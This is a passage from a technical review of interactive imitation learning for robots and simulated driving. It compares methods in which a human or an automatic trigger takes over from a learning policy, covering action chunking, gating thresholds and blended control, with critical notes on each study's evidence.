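The experiment used CARLA, a realistic simulator of city driving. Each run started the car at a random place in a town with 80 other vehicles. A separate controller managed the speed, so the policy only had to steer and brake.

All the policies began with behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of recorded driving, about 7,200 frames. Each later round consisted of 15 minutes in which the learner drove and the expert intervened, followed by retraining. Bi and colleagues compared three ways of collecting data from these rounds:

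- *Demo* kept every frame, whoever was driving.
- *CoL*, named after the Cycle-of-Learning, kept only the interventions.
- *LbB*, for learning by backtracking, kept the interventions and the relabelled frames just before them.

They combined each of these with two kinds of policy. The *branched* policy was reactive and had separate output layers for each command. The *sub-goal* policy had the two levels described above, with k = 5. The table shows the average number of frames per intervention in the six set-ups, at four frames a second.

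| Policy | Demo | CoL | LbB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched | 22 | 17 | 23 |
| Sub-goal | 20 | 23 | 25 |

The variance was between 3 and 6 in each case, so lengths typically differed from the average by about two frames. Bi and colleagues use this to argue that the amount of intervention data is roughly proportional to the number of interventions.

The main measures were how far and how long the car drove without an intervention. The branched policy trained on every frame improved moderately in the first few rounds and then levelled off, even though its dataset kept growing. Backtracking and sub-goals each increased the distance and time between interventions, and the two together did best. The combination also needed the least new data. The amount collected per round dropped sharply and stayed low, while *Demo* collected the same amount every round.

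The team then tested the sub-goal policy with backtracking at k = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. At k = 1, or a quarter of a second, it performed much like the reactive policy. It performed best at k = 5, which is 1.25 seconds, or about 17 metres at the car's set speed of 50 km/h. Performance fell at higher values, which Bi and colleagues attribute to the lower level's difficulty in following distant sub-goals.

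This result fits the predicted trade-off, but 1.25 seconds is too short to compensate for a long delay. In the earlier example, the overseer notices the drift at 40 centimetres from the centre and steers one second later, at 90 centimetres. With k = 5, the sub-goal for the 40-centimetre frame is the state one frame after the takeover, when the car is still about 90 centimetres out. A prompt overseer would already have had it heading back to the centre. With k = 15, the sub-goal would come almost three seconds after the takeover, when the car has probably recovered. So unless the delays in CARLA were very short, much of the benefit of sub-goals at k = 5 probably came from something other than compensating for delay.

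### Limits of the evidence

The expert in CARLA combined a standard automatic controller, which computed the steering from a planned route, with a person who took over when the car got stuck in a state it could not recover from. The controller has no human reaction time, and Bi and colleagues don't report what share of the corrections came from the person. The experiment is therefore a weak test of a method for dealing with human delay.

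Bi and colleagues also show the main results only as curves, with no table of distances or times, and don't say how often they repeated each run, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the differences are. They chose k = 5 because it worked best in the same simulator and on the same measures. That gives the sub-goal policy some advantage over the branched one, which has no k to adjust.

They also tested their approach on a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled truck with three cameras. It drove among pedestrians in four situations: following a path, following a person, avoiding someone walking towards it and avoiding someone crossing in front of it. The amount of data collected per round fell as training went on. However, the truck used the branched policy with backtracking, so the experiment didn't test sub-goals. It also didn't compare the approach with any other method, and the amount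 of data may have fallen only because the overseer grew to trust the truck and intervened less.

### Action chunking

Robot policies now usually look ahead in a different way. In *action chunking*, the policy computes a sequence of actions from one observation:

o_t → (a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}).

A *chunk* is a sequence of H movements. The robot carries out all or part of a chunk before it computes another. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot policy since 2023 works this way. A chunk specifies each movement but not the state the movements should lead to, unlike a sub-goal, which specifies a later state and leaves the route open.

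Chunked policies usually outperform policies that predict one action at a time, but researchers disagree about why. Common explanations are that chunks capture the smoothness of human movement, that they leave fewer decisions in which to make a mistake, and that predicting several actions teaches the network more about the task. Lazzati and colleagues tested these explanations and found that none was enough to explain the advantage. On their 90 tasks, a policy that predicted a single action from an observation several steps old did at least as well as a chunked policy. Such a policy matches the human delay in the demonstrations. It also compounds errors less, because an older observation has been less affected by the policy's latest mistakes.

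On other tasks, delay alone did not explain the whole advantage. A chunked policy learns to predict an action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on, so it resembles an ensemble of policies with different delays. When Lazzati and colleagues ran a chunked policy one action at a time with randomly varying delays, it performed as well as normal chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots.

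The theory by Zhang and colleagues offers another explanation, but it assumes that small errors die out while a chunk runs. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked this on twelve simulated robot tasks by slightly changing one action and replaying the rest of the sequence. The analysis fits

log(deviation after j steps) ≈ α + λj,

where a positive λ means that the error grows. On a task called Square, the median λ in human demonstrations was 0.017. At that rate an error grows by about 50% in 24 steps, since exp(0.017 × 24) ≈ 1.5.

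Results were unclear for most of the states Goyal tested, but where they were clear, growth was more common than decay. Letting the policy compute a new plan after every step rarely fixed this. Goyal concludes that training should deliberately include deviations that the policy has to recover from. Interventions are one source of such examples.

### Changes in the middle of a chunk

While a robot works through a chunk, it doesn't respond to new observations. *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that this prevents the robot from reacting promptly to moving objects. A car starting a two-second chunk at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres before it could respond to a van pulling out.

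In tabletop tasks, following a plan made before the scene changed seems to do less harm than one might expect. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) changed the scene while simulated robots were carrying out an instruction. The study tested ten published policies that executed between 1 and 20 actions before taking a new observation, and each policy's success rate fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. In a separate set of runs, the same changes were present from the start of the instruction, and comparing the two sets shows how much the timing mattered.

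When the change affected only what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera or a noisy image, performance dropped 5.4 points less if the change came mid-movement. For one policy, X-VLA, which executed 20 actions at a time, most of this advantage came from actions it had already planned from the clear image. When something physical changed, the timing made no detectable difference. After the target object moved, only 27 of the 150 failures passed through its old position, so most failures weren't simply the robot reaching for that spot. But the object stayed still after it moved, unlike traffic, which keeps moving.

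### When an overseer interrupts a chunk

If an overseer takes over halfway through a chunk, the remaining actions are out of date, because the policy planned them for a robot that would have completed the first half by itself. If the robot resumed the old chunk when the overseer returned control, it would carry out the end of a movement from the wrong starting point.

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by having the policy keep updating its plan during a takeover, and their headset shows the updated plans. Their robot performs 20 actions a second and each chunk contains 30 actions, but the policy computes a new chunk after every 10, whoever is in control. When the operator lets go, the robot immediately continues with the latest plan.

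*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the jerk that can occur when a new chunk of actions ignores the operator's last movement. The robot performs 50 actions a second and keeps moving while the computer works out the next chunk. The system therefore fixes the first few actions of the new chunk to the operator's latest ones, and the policy fills in the rest. The number of fixed actions depends on how long the computation takes; for example, the system fixes five actions if it takes a tenth of a second.

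Chunking may also make it harder to know when to take over. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, warn that a robot running a chunked policy can keep moving smoothly after it has drifted into an unfamiliar state and stopped making progress. An overseer watching for jerky or hesitant movement could miss this.

### Corrections shorter than a chunk

A chunked policy trains on complete sequences of H actions. A correction of n actions contains

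n − H + 1

of them, or none if n is smaller than H. Tang and Zhi use chunks of 100 actions at 30 actions a second, which is 3.3 seconds. They store each correction separately so that no training example mixes the operator's actions with the policy's. A five-second correction then provides 51 examples, but a two-second correction provides none, however useful it was.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, solve this by telling the teacher to keep control for at least 16 steps after taking over, which is the length of one of their chunks. This guarantees a usable example, but the teacher sometimes has to keep going after the problem is solved.

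The method also requires a prediction of what the robot would have done at each step of the correction. The policy's older plans are a poor guide because the teacher has moved the robot off the planned path, so the computer uses the policy to generate new predictions more often during a takeover than usual.

In one real-world test, a robot had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. After training on 50 demonstrations, it failed all 40 trials from the hardest starting positions. After another 40 runs with corrections, Li and colleagues' method succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, and ordinary imitation of the same data succeeded in 23. Corrections can therefore help a chunked policy a lot if they are long enough.

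Jiang and colleagues keep shorter corrections by letting a training example continue after the operator lets go. If the operator makes a one-second correction of 20 actions, the policy's next 10 actions can complete the chunk. Although the policy chose those 10 actions, they come from a plan the operator has just seen and accepted. The approach also worked with X-VLA, a large pretrained model, which averaged 76.9% success with their method and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

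Another option is to train on the whole run. Liu and colleagues tested this on two long tasks for a two-armed robot, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. In each of two rounds, they collected 60 successful runs per task in which an operator corrected the policy. They trained one policy on the complete runs and another on only the parts where the operator was in control. Both also used the original human demonstrations. The table shows average task progress, a score for the stages completed.

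| Training data from the robot | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Interventions only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |

The interventions alone produced most of the improvement, but the complete runs added another ten points by the end. This supports the concern about short clips, because complete runs show how a correction connects to the movements before and after it. However, complete runs also contain more data, and Liu and colleagues did not compare equal amounts, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The policy's own actions were also safer to copy than usual, since every run in the dataset had ended in success.

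## Machine-triggered interventions and shared control

An expert who decides when to take over has to watch the whole time, even if the learner needs help for only a few seconds an hour, so one expert can train only one machine at a time. In machine-gated methods, a program monitors the learner and calls the expert when it detects trouble, so the expert can do other work or look after several machines.

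Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the overseer during a run as

burden = C × (L + I).

C is the number of interventions, I is the number of actions the overseer takes in each, and L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, measured in steps. In the 15-minute run with 30 interventions of 22 frames, a switching time of four frames would give 30 × 26 = 780 frames, or 3 minutes 15 seconds. The formula leaves out the time spent watching between interventions, which is reasonable if the overseer is free until called but greatly understates the work of a human-gated overseer.

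### How a program calls for help

Most machine-gated methods follow the same steps:

1. At each moment, the program estimates how unfamiliar or risky the situation is.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate is too high, the program calls the overseer, who takes control.
4. The overseer drives until a separate test indicates that the learner can continue.
5. The computer adds the overseer's actions to the data and retrains the policy.

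Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, trace the idea back to a 2007 algorithm by Chernova and Veloso. The DAgger versions began with SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). SafeDAgger trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the learner's action is close to what the expert would do. If the predicted difference is too large, the expert drives. In simulated driving, this reduced the number of queries to the expert and made training more efficient.

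Hoque and colleagues object that the size of the difference is a poor measure of danger. A robot hand moving through empty space can stray several centimetres from the expert's path without harm, but a few millimetres matter when it closes on an object. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, add that training the safety policy requires an expert to label any state on demand, which people find difficult.

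### Novelty, risk and a budget

ThriftyDAgger calls the overseer if a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, each trained on a different random sample of the overseer's data. HG-DAgger's doubt also measures ensemble disagreement, but ThriftyDAgger uses it to determine whether the policy or the overseer is in control.

Some difficult states are familiar, such as the moment when a robot lines up a ring with a peg. The other test therefore estimates the chance of success:

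risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, discounted for the time it takes. Because of the discount, a high risk can simply mean that the robot still has a long way to go.

The program sets the thresholds from a budget the user chooses, which is the share of steps that should trigger a call. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 past steps, the program sets the novelty threshold so that the 100 most novel steps exceed it, and does the same for risk. Because the budget applies to each test separately, the total can reach about 2%. In one experiment, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

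Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the overseer's and its risk is below the median of past steps. This condition is stricter than the one for calling the overseer, which makes interventions longer but less frequent.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. The trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, it succeeded in 49. However, ThriftyDAgger used 43.6 human actions per successful training run and HG-DAgger only 20.3, so some of its advantage may come from having more corrections to learn from. On a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs, the two methods needed about the same number of human actions. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger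 in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

The advantage was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. With the machine-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and didn't play. LazyDAgger, also in the table, is a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for returning control.

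| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | – |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 |

ThriftyDAgger required only about 9% fewer human actions than HG-DAgger. It reduced the demand on participants' attention more, since they could play cards between calls and the robots still completed 80% more tasks. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger.

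Even so, they were controlling a robot for about half of the 350 steps. That is roughly 60 steps per robot, so six such robots would have taken up all of one person's time. The robots also stood idle for an average of 26 steps, which is harmless for a robot arm but would be dangerous for a car in traffic.

### Learning when an expert would step in

A fixed budget keeps the number of calls to the expert roughly constant, even as the policy improves. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), who also developed Predictive Preference Learning, instead train a program to predict when an expert would intervene.

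Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) starts with two runs in which the expert decides when to take over. It then trains a neural network to score the expert's actions −1 and, in the same states, to score the learner's action +1 if it differs too much from the expert's. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so AIM can call the expert before the learner makes a mistake. AIM calls the expert when the score is higher than about 95% of those for the learner's past states, and returns control to the learner when the two would act similarly.

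In a driving simulator, each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For human-gated methods, this included time spent watching, which makes the comparison fairer than if only corrections counted. HG-DAgger's expert spent more than half of the 2,000 steps watching. AIM's policy succeeded 82% of the time, almost as often as the expert (84%), compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger.

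Over the whole of training, AIM's expert drove for 24% of all steps and ThriftyDAgger's for 21%, so AIM's improvement came from better-timed calls, not fewer ones. In a simple maze-like task, AIM used about 400 expert steps compared with ThriftyDAgger's 2,000, and still succeeded more often (63% against 42%).

The expert in these tests was a trained neural network, which never gets tired or reacts late. In the driving test, the learner drove by itself for about 5,800 steps, mostly without supervision. On a real road, any danger that AIM failed to predict during those steps could have caused a crash.

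### Calls triggered by unexpected forces

Physical contact gives a more direct sign of trouble. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a policy that predicts the forces on a robot's hand as well as its movements. Fifty times a second, a program compares the predicted force F̂ with the measured force F and calls the operator if

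‖F̂ − F‖₁ > c.

The left side adds up the differences between measurement and prediction for force along three axes and torque about three axes. If a plug hits the edge of its socket instead of sliding in, the measured force suddenly differs greatly from the prediction. The robot then stops, and the operator guides its arm by hand.

The researchers tested the trigger on five plug-insertion tasks, two in simulation and three on a real robot. They set each threshold so that the trigger caught every failure in the test. On average, 98.8% of its alarms were then correct. With three other signals, including errors in the predicted position, 73% to 76% were correct, so about a quarter of the alarms would have wasted the operator's time.

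The perfect detection rate was a condition of the test, so it doesn't show that the trigger would catch every new failure. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how much human time the trigger saved. The trigger is useful only for failures that produce unusual forces, which in a car may not occur until the crash.

### Automating the correction as well

*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, reduces the human's part further by providing automatic corrections. The learner trains by reinforcement learning, and a scheduling program chooses among three ways of controlling the robot:

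- The learner's own policy can continue.
- A controller can steer the robot back to a successful demonstration.
- A task-specific program can combine basic actions such as moving and gripping.

The scheduler learns the value of each option from the results, with a small penalty for using the automatic corrections. It learns when to intervene, which correction to use and when to return control, but it doesn't create new corrections. It also lets the policy run uncorrected for short periods, because otherwise the scheduler might keep using a reliable correction and never detect that the policy had improved.

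On five real tasks, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector, the average success rate was 89.67%, while the best earlier methods reached 83.67%. A person controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 14.29% for the next lowest method and 54.03% for one that relied on a human operator for all corrections.

Automatic corrections still controlled the robot for more than half of training, and someone had to prepare the program for each task. When the researchers removed that program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Choosing among the options at random, with fixed probabilities, lowered success only from 88.33% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other. Much of the reduction in human effort therefore came from preparing good corrections in advance. The 0.77% figure also leaves out the time a person spent watching in case of an emergency.

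### When the policy is confident and wrong

The main safety objection to machine gating is that the program does not call the expert when the policy is confident but wrong. The networks in an ensemble learn from similar data, so they can all make the same mistake. Cai and colleagues show a case where the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. Later, the ensemble triggered a call on a bend that the learner was handling well.

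HG-DAgger's uncertainty threshold had a similar limit, since the policy still collided in states that the threshold classed as safe. Under machine gating, the overseer is probably busy elsewhere when the program fails to detect a danger.

ASkDAgger, a method from Luijkx and colleagues, calibrates the threshold against the learner's actual mistakes. Each time the learner asks for help, it shows the teacher its planned action, which the teacher accepts or rejects. The method uses these responses to estimate how often plans fail at each level of uncertainty. It then adjusts the threshold to reach a chosen *sensitivity*, the share of the learner's failures that lead to a request for help.

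The program also asks about some plans at random, including confident ones. Without these questions, it would never find out how often confident plans are wrong. If the threshold catches a share σ of failures and the program asks at random with probability p, then

sensitivity = σ + p × (1 − σ).

With p at 20%, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of failures for total sensitivity to reach 90%. If uncertainty predicts failure poorly, the program has to lower the threshold and call the teacher more often, so the problem shows up as extra work. During retraining, ASkDAgger also gives the most weight to recent mistakes that the learner made with high confidence.

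In tests on recognising handwritten digits, the method tracked nine sensitivity targets from 10% to 90%. It also kept to a 90% target in simulated pick-and-place tasks. But 90% sensitivity misses one failure in ten, and a threshold based on past failures can't guarantee the same rate for a new kind of danger. Because a person has to review each plan, the method suits occasional decisions, such as where to pick up an object, but would not work for steering a car many times a second.

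Another reply is to keep a human as a backstop. FIRE, the method by Ablett and colleagues, trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. If the learner's behaviour looks unlike the expert's for β steps in a row, the robot stops and asks the person whether it is about to fail. The person can also stop the robot if the program misses a failure. The answers change β:

- If the person agrees with the warning, β stays the same.
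- If it was a false alarm, β rises by 1, so warnings become rarer.
- If the program missed a failure, β falls by 3, so warnings come sooner.

The researchers chose the larger change for missed failures because they considered these worse. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the policies reached success rates above 80% within 50 minutes. The warnings were usually better than chance, but they were sometimes worse than an ensemble's and didn't consistently improve with more data. They were right more often than not only when β was at least 30 to 50 steps, depending on the task, which is three to five seconds in runs that lasted only seven or eight seconds.

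A person acting as a backstop for failures that the program misses also has to watch all the time, which machine gating was supposed to make unnecessary. Their vigilance will probably suffer if those failures are rare. A slow robot arm can stop safely and wait for help, but a car on a motorway can't.

### Jumps when control changes hands

No matter how the takeover starts, the person's controls may not match the machine's position. The problem is worst with robot hands that have many joints. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses hands with 20 joints each, which copy the finger positions of an operator wearing gloves. If the robot is gripping a pen while the operator's hand is open, switching control immediately would make the robot drop the pen. The recording would also begin with the operator adjusting their fingers, and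 the policy would learn this as part of the correction.

Their system prevents this in three steps. The operator first chooses a moment from the last five seconds, and the robot returns to its position at that time. A screen then shows both poses so that the operator can match the robot's. After the takeover, the command to the hand changes gradually over two seconds:

command = (1 − s/2) × robot's last command + (s/2) × operator's command,

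where s is the number of seconds since the takeover. If a finger joint is at 60 degrees and the operator's is at 20, the command after half a second is 50 degrees.

With 200 demonstrations, the policy passed a marker from one hand to the other in 10% of trials. Adding 50 corrections raised this to 65%, and another 50 raised it to 70%. On all four tasks that allowed takeovers, corrections worked better than the same number of extra demonstrations. But 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of human work, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations, so the advantage per hour is smaller. The method couldn't correct the policy on a fifth task, rotating the marker within one hand, because the robot could not return the marker to its earlier position.

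Huang and colleagues smooth the recording instead. Their program finds the point on the robot's path closest to where the operator's correction began, then bends the preceding stretch of path towards it. Like backtracking, this creates labels for movements that nobody made. In a simulated test, leaving out the smooth transition lowered success only from 96% to 92% over 50 trials, so the transition may have made little difference.

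### Blending the two commands

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, avoid a complete switch. A person still watches and decides when to intervene, but the robot then carries out a mixture of the two commands:

executed action = (1 − α) × human's action + α × policy's action.

HG-DAgger is the special case in which α is 0 during an intervention and 1 at all other times. BlenDAgger calculates α from three numbers. S measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, C is the policy's confidence, and M is how hard the person pushes the controls:

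α = f(S, M) × f(C, M)

f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (w − M − 0.5))).

When the two commands point the same way, the policy is fully confident, and the person pushes lightly (S = 1, C = 1, M = 0.2), α is about 0.91 and the executed command comes mostly from the policy. α is almost zero when the person pushes as hard as possible or when the commands point in opposite directions. In the case of opposite commands, the low α reduces the danger of averaging a left turn and a right turn into a collision. To avoid sudden changes, the system moves α only halfway to its new value at each step.

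With corrections from two members of the research team, BlenDAgger did better than HG-DAgger on two real tasks. It succeeded 50% of the time at scooping almonds into a bag, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and 70% of the time at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Changes of control were also 57% smoother with BlenDAgger, although both methods gradually introduced the human's command at the start of an intervention.

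In a separate study, 14 inexperienced people completed the tasks faster with blending and spent fewer steps intervening, but they didn't find it clearly less demanding. Their corrections also improved the policies less than the experts' had.

How quickly the person can override the policy matters for safety. The robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely with BlenDAgger, 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, and 1.15 seconds with a fixed half-and-half mixture. A car at 50 km/h would travel 16 metres in 1.15 seconds, so a blended system needs a way for the person to gain full control quickly.

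Blending also makes interventions harder to distinguish from demonstrations. In the earlier 15-minute run, the overseer controlled 18% of the frames. If the policy had supplied half of each command during those frames, the overseer's share of control would have been 9%, but they would have been just as busy. In BlenDAgger's experiments, the policy's average share during interventions was 50% for the experts and 57% for the inexperienced participants. If a person used blending throughout a run, the result would be a demonstration given with the policy's help.

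Under shared control, the designer has to decide which action the learner should copy. Zhu and colleagues record the operator's command, even while the robot is carrying out a mixture of the operator's and the policy's commands. Smith and colleagues train on the mixture, so the policy partly imitates itself. They also tried training on the human's commands, but only on a simulated coffee-making task, where success after three rounds was 23%, compared with 27% for the mixture.
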